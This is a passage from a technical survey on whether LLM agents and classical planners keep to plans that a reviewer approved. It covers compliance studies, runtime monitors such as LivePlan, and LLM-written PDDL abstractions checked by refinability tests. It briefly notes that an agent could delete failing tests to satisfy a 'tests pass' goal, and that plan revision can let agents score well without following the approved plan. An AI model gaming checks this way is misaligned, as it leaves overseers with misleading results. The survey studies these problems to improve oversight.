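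Some of these deviations were sensible. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 problems that it had failed to solve with one. Random variation between runs explained many, but between 4 and 16 per model remained when Liu and colleagues counted only problems with consistent results. The plan had required a test that reproduced the fault, but the model wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and corrected the fault. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may also have seen the solution to a public problem during training.

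#### Reminders and poor plans

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. It improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the plan, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. The reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks such as exploring unrelated directories.

An incomplete plan could be worse than none. GPT-5 mini did only slightly worse when SWE-agent gave it no plan, but much worse when the plan left out validation, which it normally uses to find mistakes in its first attempt. Both GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the fault less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan. The omission seems to have acted partly as an instruction to skip that work, so a reviewer who shortens a plan may remove checks that the agent would otherwise have made.

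DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence about the effect of poor plans because changes to the plan's wording disrupted the model's use of tools. It wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 runs when the plan omitted reproduction, and in 413 runs when the plan only added a summary at the end.

The models also did not always follow the plan when its steps were reordered. Devstral-small usually reproduced the fault before patching the code, even when the plan put the patch first. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more often and solved 196 problems instead of 191, but this gain disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation.

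On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data, compliance fell by 13 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in particular spent much of their effort on repeated navigation and patching without reaching validation. Liu and colleagues used only 31 problems for this comparison, selected because at least one model could solve them with the standard plan. Compliance may have fallen because the problems were harder, because the models were less familiar with them, or both.

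### How often agents keep to their own plans

SWE-agent's standard plan is the same for every problem. An agent that asks for approval usually writes a plan for the task at hand. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had their agents write such plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. They tested three models on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified.

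The agent first chose one of four types of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed, while a sequential plan can be revised after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan contains several alternatives. The agent then received its own plan as text and worked in the usual way, reasoning briefly, acting and looking at the result.

A program checked whether the agent's actions matched all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. These are the percentages of runs that kept the declared structure:

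| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks. That range excludes WebArena, where agents did better, and Gemma-4's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

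Longer plans survived less often. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest percentage among the three models:

| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

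Few plans had more than ten steps on some benchmarks, so the last column is less certain than the others.

Part of the decline is expected, because a plan fails the check if a single step is missing. In ALFWorld, Gemma-4 kept 49.6 percent of its plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to about 86 percent reliability per step. At that rate it would have kept about 36 percent of its plans with six or seven steps, but it kept only 4.8 percent. Either the model became less reliable at each step or the tasks that needed longer plans were harder to carry out as planned.

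#### Disagreement about what counts as following the plan

Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71 percent of them, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the program is about as reliable as a human judge. It also means the percentages above are rough estimates. The low agreement between people shows how hard it is to decide whether a list of actions carries out a plan written in natural language. If the plan's steps were operators, one could decide this using Knoblock's definition of refinement.

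The program also doesn't check whether an action worked. In one published trace, an agent planned to put a pillow on a sofa and issued two commands for the same pillow, "put" and then "move". The program checks for an action that matches the planned step, but not whether the pillow is on the sofa. In the test-suite example, a check of this type could confirm that the agent ran the suite after editing the code, but not what the edit did.

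### Judging plans with language models

A language model can assess the meaning of an action as well as its place in the order. The Goal-Plan-Action evaluation in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses several models as judges, each with instructions for a different type of failure. One judge assesses plan quality (how well the plan suits the goal and the available tools), and another assesses plan adherence (how closely the actions follow the planned steps). Others assess whether the result meets the user's goal, whether each step is consistent with what came before, and how efficiently the agent worked.

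This separates the two faults better than a single score does. An agent can adhere strictly to a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem. Deleting the failing tests might count as full adherence to "make the test suite pass", but a judge that compares the result with the user's goal could still reject it.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on runs by research agents in which people had already marked the errors. In 59 runs reserved for testing, the judges together found 267 of the 281 marked errors. A single judge with general instructions found at most 154. The results for the two judges concerned with plans were less even:

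| Judge | Marked errors of its type | Share it found | Share of its objections that matched a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 52% |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 37% |

The last column probably understates the judges' accuracy, because Jia and colleagues found that some unmatched objections were real errors that people had missed. A person using the adherence judge would still have to review many objections that may be false alarms. The study also did not test plan adherence for coding agents, because the SWE-bench runs it used contained no explicit plans.

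A plan can look good and still fail. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between rating and success on individual tasks never exceeded 0.18. When DeepSeek-V4 worked from its plans as text, the plans averaged 2.84 and it completed 48 percent of the tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53, but a program that carried them out as alternatives completed over 90 percent. If human reviewers rate plans in a similar way, their approval is a weak guide to whether the agent will succeed.

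### Enforcing the plan in software

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each type of plan, so that the software determined what happened next. For a hierarchical plan, for instance, it passed each subgoal to a worker in turn. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, type chosen by the model | Enforced, best single type |
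|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Providing the plan as text made little difference, and DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified with a plan than without one. Enforcing the plan helped every model on both benchmarks.

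Enforcement explains only part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.92. The higher score comes from the search executor, which could try up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keep the best result. Hierarchical plans, which didn't have this advantage, still reached 0.84. When Oota and colleagues let the agent without a plan try three times and keep the best result, search still led by 0.12 to 0.38 on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 0.36 to 0.44 comes from hierarchical plans, so repeated attempts don't explain it. The last column also shows results for the best plan type, identified after the fact, and the models weren't good at choosing it in advance.

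Not every executor makes the agent follow the plan that a person would have approved. The search executor carries out several plans when the reviewer may have wanted only one, and outside a simulation the agent may not be able to start over after a bad attempt. The sequential executor completed 100 percent of its planned steps on ALFWorld, but it could revise the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical executor kept the steps in order but completed the whole plan in only 30 to 41 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. Its plans were longer than those of the other executors, and the agent could take at most 24 actions per task.

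Training can have a similar weakness. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025) trains small models to follow plans, using another model to score each action. An action scores 2 if it fully matches the current step in meaning, 1 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't match. But the planner updates the remaining steps after every action and can revise them when the agent has departed from the plan, so an agent can score well against the current plan without following the original one.

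LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, keeps the standard plan and uses fixed rules to check, before each action, whether the agent is about to skip a phase, for example by changing code before it has located the fault or submitting a change it hasn't validated. If so, LivePlan blocks the action and gives the agent advice, either prepared in advance or generated by a stronger language model. After a set number of blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed, even if the agent then skips a phase, so that the run doesn't stall.

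Liu and colleagues measured the percentage of problems solved with and without LivePlan:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, without | With LivePlan | SWE-bench Pro, without | With LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 21.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 48.4 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2 | 79.2 | 52.5 | 58.0 |

Much of the improvement came from the stronger model's advice. On SWE-bench Pro, the rules with only prepared messages added 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, while the full system added 5.5 to 15.2. The rules also cover unproductive behaviour such as repeating the same action, so the results don't isolate the effect of enforcing the plan.

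None of these controlled studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow their plans more reliably. LivePlan's results are only weak evidence on whether they do. MiniMax-M2.5, the most capable of its three models, gained less than half as many percentage points as the others, as expected if better models need less correction. But it also started with fewer unsolved problems. On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan helped all three models solve a net 17 to 19 percent of the problems they had previously failed, so by this measure the most capable model benefited about as much as the others.

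## High-level models written by language models and checked against low-level ones

A language model can write a formal model of the task instead of planning in English. The steps then have stated preconditions and effects, and an ordinary planner can find the plan. Most of this research uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for planners, which describes operators much as STRIPS does. A domain file contains the operators, and a problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal.

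As with handwritten operators, a plan is only as reliable as these files, so they need checking, ideally against a more detailed model.

### Abstractions written for a stated purpose

In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a detailed domain and problem in PDDL, a short description in English and a purpose for the abstraction, such as leaving out the view from a hotel room. GPT-4o returned an abstract domain and problem with an explanation of its choices. The researchers ran each of the 35 examples five times. The examples were new, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

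Human experts scored the share of the required changes that GPT-4o had made correctly. These are the lowest and highest average scores among the examples of each kind:

| Kind of abstraction | Example | Required changes made correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a parameter | Book a room without specifying its view | 97–100% |
| Merging alternative actions | "Book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 87–100% |
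| Merging a sequence | "Enter user name" and "enter password" become "log in" | 48–100% |
| Merging alternative sequences | "Schedule a hall and lecture there" and "install video software and lecture online" become one action | 44–70% |

The prompts for the last three kinds included a worked example.

Before the experts reviewed the files, the plan validator VAL checked them for syntax errors and Fast Downward tried to find a plan. The experts then compared the result with a sample abstraction. They were needed because a domain can have several correct abstractions. In a cooking example, the steps wash, chop, marinate and grill become "prepare" and "cook", and marinating can belong to either. A reviewer who approves "prepare" would need to know whether the planner's version includes marinating.

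The researchers did not ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping, which would translate the high-level facts and actions into low-level ones. Without a mapping, nobody can test whether the abstraction is sound. Banihashemi and colleagues propose a formal test that requires a mapping that fits the stated purpose and makes the abstraction sound and complete. They expect existing model-checking techniques could run this test once a mapping is available, but leave both the mapping and the test to future work. The experts' scores can't replace this test, because a single wrong precondition can make an abstraction unsound even if everything else is right.

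GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at writing the facts that make up their preconditions and effects, which any guarantee depends on. Some of its other mistakes would mislead a reviewer. In one domain, it merged collecting a restaurant order and delivering it into a single action, although the experts expected two. In another, it turned both fixing bugs and drawing a wireframe (a sketch of a screen layout) into work on a "task". Its explanations also sometimes contradicted the domain it had written.

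### The refinability check

Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, ask a language model for a refinement mapping and test the result with a program. They work on generalized planning, which looks for one plan that solves a family of problems.

In one family of problems, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. In the abstraction, N is the number of balls not yet in their target rooms, and three true-or-false facts record whether the robot is carrying a ball, whether it is in a room with a ball to collect, and whether it is in the target room of a ball it carries. The abstract actions are going to a ball, picking it up, going to its target room and dropping it. Conditions can test only whether N is zero, so the same plan works for any number of balls. The mapping defines N as a count over the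 low-level facts and matches each abstract action with a low-level one.

The program applies four checks and reports the first failure to the language model, which then revises the abstraction:

1. A solver looks for a solution to the abstract problem.
2. For each training problem, the program translates the initial state and goal into abstract terms and confirms that the solution yields a high-level plan for them.
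3. The program tries to carry out that plan in the low-level problem, one action at a time. This is the refinability check.
4. If every step can be carried out but the goal is not reached, the program looks for the step after which the goal went out of reach.

In the refinability check, the program takes the next high-level action and tries a low-level action that the mapping allows and whose preconditions hold. It translates the resulting low-level state into a high-level one and compares it with the state the abstraction predicts. If the two match, it goes on to the next high-level action. If they differ, it tries another low-level action, and when none is left it backtracks to the previous step.

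Suppose the language model wrote a drop action that lowers N in any room, when it should do so only in the ball's target room. If there is one ball, which starts in the robot's room and belongs in the next room, the high-level plan is to pick it up and drop it. The program tries this with the left gripper. The abstraction predicts N = 0 after the drop, but the ball is still in the wrong room, so N is actually 1. The program backtracks, tries the right gripper and gets the same mismatch. Because every attempt fails at the drop, the program can report that action and the two conflicting states to the language model.

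#### Results

Cui and colleagues tested four language models on seven families of problems. Each run used four training problems and allowed up to ten rounds of corrections, and the researchers then tried the abstraction on ten new problems. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved, first without corrections and then with them:

| Family | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen 3 Max |
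|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 70 → 100 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Heavy (stacking by weight) | 75 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 50 |
| Ferry | 15 → 100 | 15 → 100 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 0 |
| Gripper | 0 → 85 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 0 → 40 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Spanner | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Forest | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The percentages are rough, since they average only four runs. The first check found most of the errors, in cases where the solver could not solve the abstract problem. The refinability check found between 1.6 and 1.8 errors per run for three of the models. It found only 0.4 for Qwen, probably because few of Qwen's abstractions reached it. The fourth check found no errors.

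The two complete failures result partly from limits of the method. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end. GPT-5.2 kept proposing the abstract action "walk to a spanner". This is sensible, but it can take several low-level steps, and the method allows only one for each abstract action. Forest needs the distance between two points, which the language for abstract facts can't express.

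#### Samples and proofs

GPT-5.2 also often assumed that the worker in Spanner could walk back along the corridor. Suppose a language model made this mistake about a family of problems in which most corridors run both ways. If the training problems had no one-way corridor, the abstraction would pass all four checks but fail on the first new problem that had one. Cui and colleagues call an abstraction approximately sound if it is sound for a finite set of problems, so it may be unsound for others. Passing the checks doesn't fully establish even approximate soundness, because the program follows one high-level plan per training problem and stops at the first refinement that works. Cui and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee a correct abstraction.

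In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a general plan, in the form of a program, and a proof that it works. They used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof must show that for every problem that meets the stated constraints, the program returns a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order and reaches the goal. Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of the 13 domains. Earlier programs written by language models had solved every test problem in such domains, but showing that they would solve the rest required manual analysis.

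The proof is only as good as the constraints, which people supplied. It is about the concrete plans that the program returns, so a reviewer who approved an abstract plan would need a different theorem, showing that every returned plan refines the approved one.

### TheoryCoder

TheoryCoder, a system that learns to play grid-based computer games, obtains its low-level model by acting. In the original version, described by Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, people wrote the high-level operators in PDDL. They also wrote the functions that determine whether a high-level fact holds in a given state of the game. GPT-4o wrote only the low-level model, a Python program that predicts what each basic action does. The system works as follows:

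1. It takes up to ten random actions, and GPT-4o writes a first version of the program from the results.
2. Fast Downward finds a plan made up of high-level operators.
3. For each operator in turn, a breadth-first search uses the program to find basic actions that produce the operator's effects.
4. TheoryCoder carries out these actions in the game. If the plan fails, GPT-4o receives the differences between the predicted and observed states and revises the program.
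5. If there are no differences to explain the failure, TheoryCoder tries out other operators whose preconditions hold, to discover rules that the program lacks.

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players change the rules by pushing words together. Forming "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. The program predicted that the rock would stay a rock, and when the game showed a flag, GPT-4o added the missing rule. Another level, where pushing a rock into "goop" destroys both, took four revisions. The first revision removed only the rock.

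Ahmed and colleagues compared the system with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that planned each level directly and had up to six attempts. They counted calls to the language model:

| Game | Levels | Calls by TheoryCoder | Calls by o1 | Levels o1 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba Is You | 13 | 7 | 39 | 5 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 2 | 49 | 5 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 4 |
| Push Boulders 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 3 |

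The researchers report no failed levels for TheoryCoder. Comparing the number of calls favours TheoryCoder, since o1 needs at least one call per level while TheoryCoder needs one only to write or revise its program. TheoryCoder also had the advantage of handwritten operators. But when they gave o1 the correct rules and a winning high-level plan for each level of Baba Is You, it still failed four levels.

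The high-level operators also made the search much faster. On the second Sokoban level, planning took 0.4 seconds with them and 150 seconds without.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into holes, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The high-level operator "push to hole" stores one box. If that were its only effect, the search could jam the second box against a wall while storing the first, and the rest of the plan would have no refinement. TheoryCoder can refine each step without making the next one impossible only because the researchers foresaw this problem and added a second effect, that no box is stuck.

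#### Learning the high-level operators

In TheoryCoder-2, the language model also writes the high-level operators and the functions that connect them to the game. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the initial state, a description of the goal and a few examples from an unrelated toy problem. The system keeps what it has learned for later levels. It used about 33,000 tokens (units of text) to learn to unlock doors in BabyAI, but only 2,000 to 2,500 on each of three harder levels that combined this with picking up objects. It solved two of the three, more than any system it was compared with, and no system solved the third.

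TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens over all 13 tasks. A system whose language model wrote new PDDL files for every task used about 443,000, and on the harder tasks its files often contained errors that made the plan invalid or the problem unsolvable.

Whether the connecting functions were correct depended on how the game data represented doors. When the data listed open doors under the name "open_door", GPT-4o wrote functions that worked only if open doors disappeared from the data. The functions were consistently correct once each door had separate entries for closed and locked. These functions determine whether an approved step such as "open the door" counts as done, so an error in them changes what the approval means.

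Neither version proves that its low-level model is correct. TheoryCoder checks for prediction errors only after a plan fails, so an error that doesn't stop the plan can remain. It also has to take an action to detect that its prediction was wrong, which is harmless in a game that can restart.

### Gaps between the formal model and the task

The low-level model can be wrong even if it runs without errors. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), five language models formalised nine simple games with known rules. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference in 8 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 27, so the problem isn't confined to older models. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a model also counts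 as different if it divides a situation into more states than the reference does. In open-ended situations, there may be no single correct model to compare with.

The formal goal may also differ from what the user wants. A goal such as TestsPass, for instance, allows an agent to delete the failing tests. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that a valid or solvable formal problem need not be the one the user described. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results from the Planetarium benchmark in which most of the PDDL written by language models had valid syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent had the right meaning. A reviewer can check a formal goal more exactly than an English one, but still has to notice what it leaves out.

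Many office and web tasks have no low-level model. Aghzal and colleagues classify the benchmarks for web and computer navigation as partially observable, meaning the agent never sees the full state. An agent sending a client a revised quote can see a form on a web page, but it has no description of what the company's server will do with the form, so the refinability check has no low-level model to test the steps against.

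A language model could write the missing low-level model too, but if it got the server's behavior wrong, both levels might contain the same mistake, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. TheoryCoder instead learns the low-level model from experience, which here would mean starting with up to ten random actions in the company's live system.

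## Failed refinement during execution and renewed approval

TheoryCoder discovers errors in its model by acting, which does little harm in a game that can restart. Other agents may find halfway through an approved plan that a step can't be carried out. This can happen even in a hierarchy with the downward refinement property (DRP), because the DRP is a property of the model, and its guarantee holds during execution only if the operators have the effects their descriptions list, the initial state is as described and nothing else interferes. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* starts from the premise that a robot's software can't fully model its surroundings, so the robot must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

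Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, works through an example in which a robot has to push three boxes together. The robot is in room 1 with boxes B1 and B2. Box B3 is in room 2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. STRIPS produces this plan:

1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go into room 2.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 into room 1.
6. Push B3 to B2.

The plan is correct in the model, but the model contains three errors. In reality, B1 is already next to B2, door D1 is closed, and box B5, which the model omits, blocks the robot's way.

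### Kernels and triangle tables

PLANEX, the program that carries out STRIPS plans, works out which facts must hold before each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes calls such a set of facts a kernel. The last kernel contains the facts that the goal requires, and PLANEX derives the others by working backwards:

Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

Here Pᵢ contains the preconditions of step i and Aᵢ the facts that the step adds. Each kernel therefore combines what the next step needs with what later steps and the goal need but the next step won't supply. Leaving out fixed facts and the rooms of B1 and B2, the kernels for the six-step plan are:

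| Kernel | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| 1, before step 1 | Robot in room 1, B3 in room 2, D1 open |
| 2, before step 2 | Robot next to B1, robot in room 1, B3 in room 2, D1 open |
| 3, before step 3 | B1 next to B2, robot in room 1, B3 in room 2, D1 open |
| 4, before step 4 | B1 next to B2, robot in room 2, B3 in room 2, D1 open |
| 5, before step 5 | B1 next to B2, robot in room 2, robot next to B3, D1 open |
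| 6, before step 6 | B1 next to B2, robot next to B3, B3 in room 1 |
| 7, after step 6 | B1 next to B2, B2 next to B3 |

Before every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and performs the step that follows the first true kernel it finds. If kernel 7 is true, the task is finished. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

Fikes describes how he expected the run to go. At first only kernel 1 holds, so the robot sets off for B1 and bumps into B5. It backs away, takes a picture, adds B5 to the model and tries again. This time it finds no box where B1 should be, takes another picture and corrects B1's position. Kernel 3 now holds, and PLANEX skips the push in step 2.

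The robot then reaches D1 and finds it closed. Kernels 1 to 5 all require an open door, and the last two fail because the robot hasn't yet reached B3. PLANEX gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a five-step route that goes through room 3 to fetch B3 and ends with kernel 6 true. PLANEX then returns to the original plan for the last push.

The triangle table stores all the kernels in one grid, with a row for each step's preconditions and a column for the facts it adds. Most facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX needs to test each fact only once per search. When it can't prove that B1 is next to B2, for example, it rules out kernels 3 to 7 together. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, also replaced particular rooms and doors in the plan with variables. If the robot is crossing a second room to reach a third and finds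 the door between them locked, PLANEX may fill in the variables differently and send it through a fourth room, without calling STRIPS. A reviewer who approved the general plan would have approved both routes, perhaps without realising it.

PLANEX tests the kernels against its model, so it doesn't detect the closed door until the robot gets there. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, assumes that new information reaches the monitor as logical statements, which something else must produce from sensor data.

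The kernels also contain only what the remaining steps and the goal require. If a reviewer wants the robot to stay out of room 3, no kernel includes that preference, so PLANEX takes the detour through room 3 without requesting approval.

### Acting before the plan is complete

PLANEX starts with a complete plan, but an agent can also begin executing the first abstract step before refining the later ones. Starting early lets it discover closed doors sooner, but its actions may make a later step impossible. This can happen even when the DRP holds, but not when the abstraction is sound and the model is correct.

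Another solution is to rely on actions that can be undone. Vega-Brown and Roy write that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2011) use a hierarchy to guide high-level decisions, make low-level choices arbitrarily, and trust that the system is reversible. A bad choice wastes time, but the robot can undo it and choose again.

De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, give an example where going back is impossible. On Fridays an agent travels to work, works, has drinks and travels home. It can drive home only if it has a car and is sober, and it can take a taxi or the bus only if it has no car. An agent that owns a car and chooses each step as it comes is stranded after the drinks, because none of the three options applies.

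De Silva and colleagues use a language in which the designer can mark part of a program for planning. Within that part, the agent takes a step only if, according to its model, it can complete the rest, so it would discover the problem before leaving home. Elsewhere, it acts without looking ahead, so it responds faster but may make worse choices. If one way of achieving a step fails, it tries another.

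### Repairing the plan or replacing it

When no refinement of the current step works, a planner can repair the existing plan or make a new one from the current state. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues credit Fox and colleagues with showing in 2006 that repair could produce new plans faster and with fewer revisions. Fox and colleagues called the similarity between the new plan and the old one stability. Stability matters when people have already checked the old plan, because a similar new plan takes less effort to check.

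A common measure of the distance between two plans counts the actions that appear in one but not the other. When Fikes's robot finds D1 closed, four steps of its plan remain. The new plan contains those four and two others, which take the robot into room 3 and push B3 there, so the distance is 2. The repair is small by this measure, but a reviewer who wanted room 3 left alone would object to those two actions. The measure also ignores order, so two plans with the same actions have a distance of 0 even if one makes a backup before deleting the files and the other makes it afterwards.

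Zaidins and colleagues compare three repair methods for hierarchical task networks and prove that they solve different problems. Suppose a planner can decompose a task into a, b and c or into a′, b′ and c′. It chooses the first decomposition, but c turns out to be impossible after the agent executes b.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the task as failed and start it again, so the agent ends up performing a, b, a′, b′, c′. The third method, which Zaidins and colleagues call Rewrite, requires the actions already taken and those still to come to form one valid decomposition of the task. It rejects this repair because no decomposition produces that sequence. However, Rewrite may still replace every remaining step with something quite different, which matters for approval.

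A designer can attach conditions to a decomposition as a whole, for example that a route is suitable only in dry weather. SHOPFixer checks these conditions for the rest of the plan, while IPyHOPPER checks only whether each action can be carried out. If it starts to rain but the road stays open, IPyHOPPER may continue with a route that the designer meant to exclude.

The researchers tested the methods on three planning domains, with one random disturbance per run and a limit of 300 seconds:

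| Domain | Runs | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | Repaired all | Repaired all | Repaired 60–85% |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 35 failures | 97 failures | 99 failures |
| Openstacks (filling orders) | 1,500 | Repaired all | 45 failures | Repaired all |

(The per-problem success rates for Rovers imply slightly fewer failures, 27 for SHOPFixer and 75 for IPyHOPPER.)

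In one Satellite run, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired the plan by adding a second calibration. Rewrite found no repair, because the domain's decompositions never include two calibrations without an observation between them. Few reviewers would object to the second calibration, so the strictest definition of repair doesn't always suit them best.

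Rewrite was often the slowest method because it plans again from the beginning. Zaidins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from its speed, since its designers hadn't yet tried to make it efficient. People seldom design planning domains with recovery in mind, and Zaidins and colleagues had to add an action to Openstacks that resets an order. Without it, many disturbances would have made the problem unsolvable.

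### Five cases under one approved plan

Suppose a reviewer had approved this outline before Fikes's robot set off:

1. Push B1 next to B2.
2. Bring B3 into room 1 through door D1.
3. Push B3 next to B2.

The abstract level includes which boxes are next to each other, which room each box is in, which doors are open, and which doors a box passes through. It leaves out the robot's movements. As with the puzzle, approval covers refinements that change the abstract facts only where the outline does. The conclusions below are inferences from that definition of approval.

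#### Another refinement of the same step works

B5 blocks the way to B1, so the robot goes around B5. The original approval covers this detour because the outline doesn't specify the robot's route. The DRP guarantees that such a refinement exists only if it holds in the corrected model, with the current situation as the initial state.

An abandoned attempt can leave behind changes that the approval doesn't cover. If the robot first tried to clear its path by pushing B5 into another room, it changed an abstract fact that the approved outline doesn't change. A coding agent has the same problem if it gives up on one fix and tries another while its first edits stay in the code.

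#### A refinement works only by undoing an approved result

B1 and B2 are together, but so close to D1 that B3 can't get past. The robot could push B1 away, bring in B3 and push B1 back. The final arrangement would be the one the reviewer approved, but the robot would have temporarily undone the result of line 1.

Ordered monotonicity forbids refinements from changing abstract facts, so a planner whose hierarchy has this property would never propose the detour as a refinement. It would report that it can't carry out line 2. Under a looser definition, which requires only that the approved steps appear in the right order, the detour would count as a refinement. Unless the reviewer has agreed to the looser definition, the agent needs new approval before it moves B1.

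#### The abstract steps have to change

D1 is closed, and the robot can fetch B3 only through room 3. The outline specifies D1, so the agent needs approval for a new line 2. Line 1 is done and the reviewer has already seen line 3, so a useful request would show only the new line 2 and the reason for the change.

If line 2 had been "Bring B3 into room 1", the same detour would have been one of its refinements, and the agent could have continued without asking. The wording of the outline therefore determines how often the agent has to ask for approval again. A reviewer who doesn't care about doors can avoid an interruption by leaving them out of the outline, but then won't be asked before the robot takes B3 through a room full of people.

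The DRP helps to identify this case. If the corrected hierarchy has the property and the remaining outline is still correct at the abstract level, the outline has a refinement unless the goal is unreachable. The steps then have to change only when the outline has become incorrect, as it has here because the closed door is an abstract fact. Without the DRP, a correct outline may also have to change, as in the puzzle where the small disk can't reach peg 2.

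#### The goal is out of reach

Every door to room 2 is closed, and none of the robot's four kinds of action opens a door. The approval covers nothing that would help. It doesn't allow the robot to push a different box next to B2, even if three boxes would then stand together. The agent should stop and report the problem.

By the upward solution property, a complete search of the abstract level that finds no plan proves that the goal is unreachable in the model, but a search that times out does not. In Rovers, 78 of IPyHOPPER's 97 failures were timeouts, compared with 2 of Rewrite's 99. Even Rewrite's proofs show only that no repair meets its strict definition of a repair, and SHOPFixer repaired many more of the same problems. A report that the goal "can't be met" should therefore state whether the planner completed its search and which repairs it considered.

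#### An outside event has undone an earlier result

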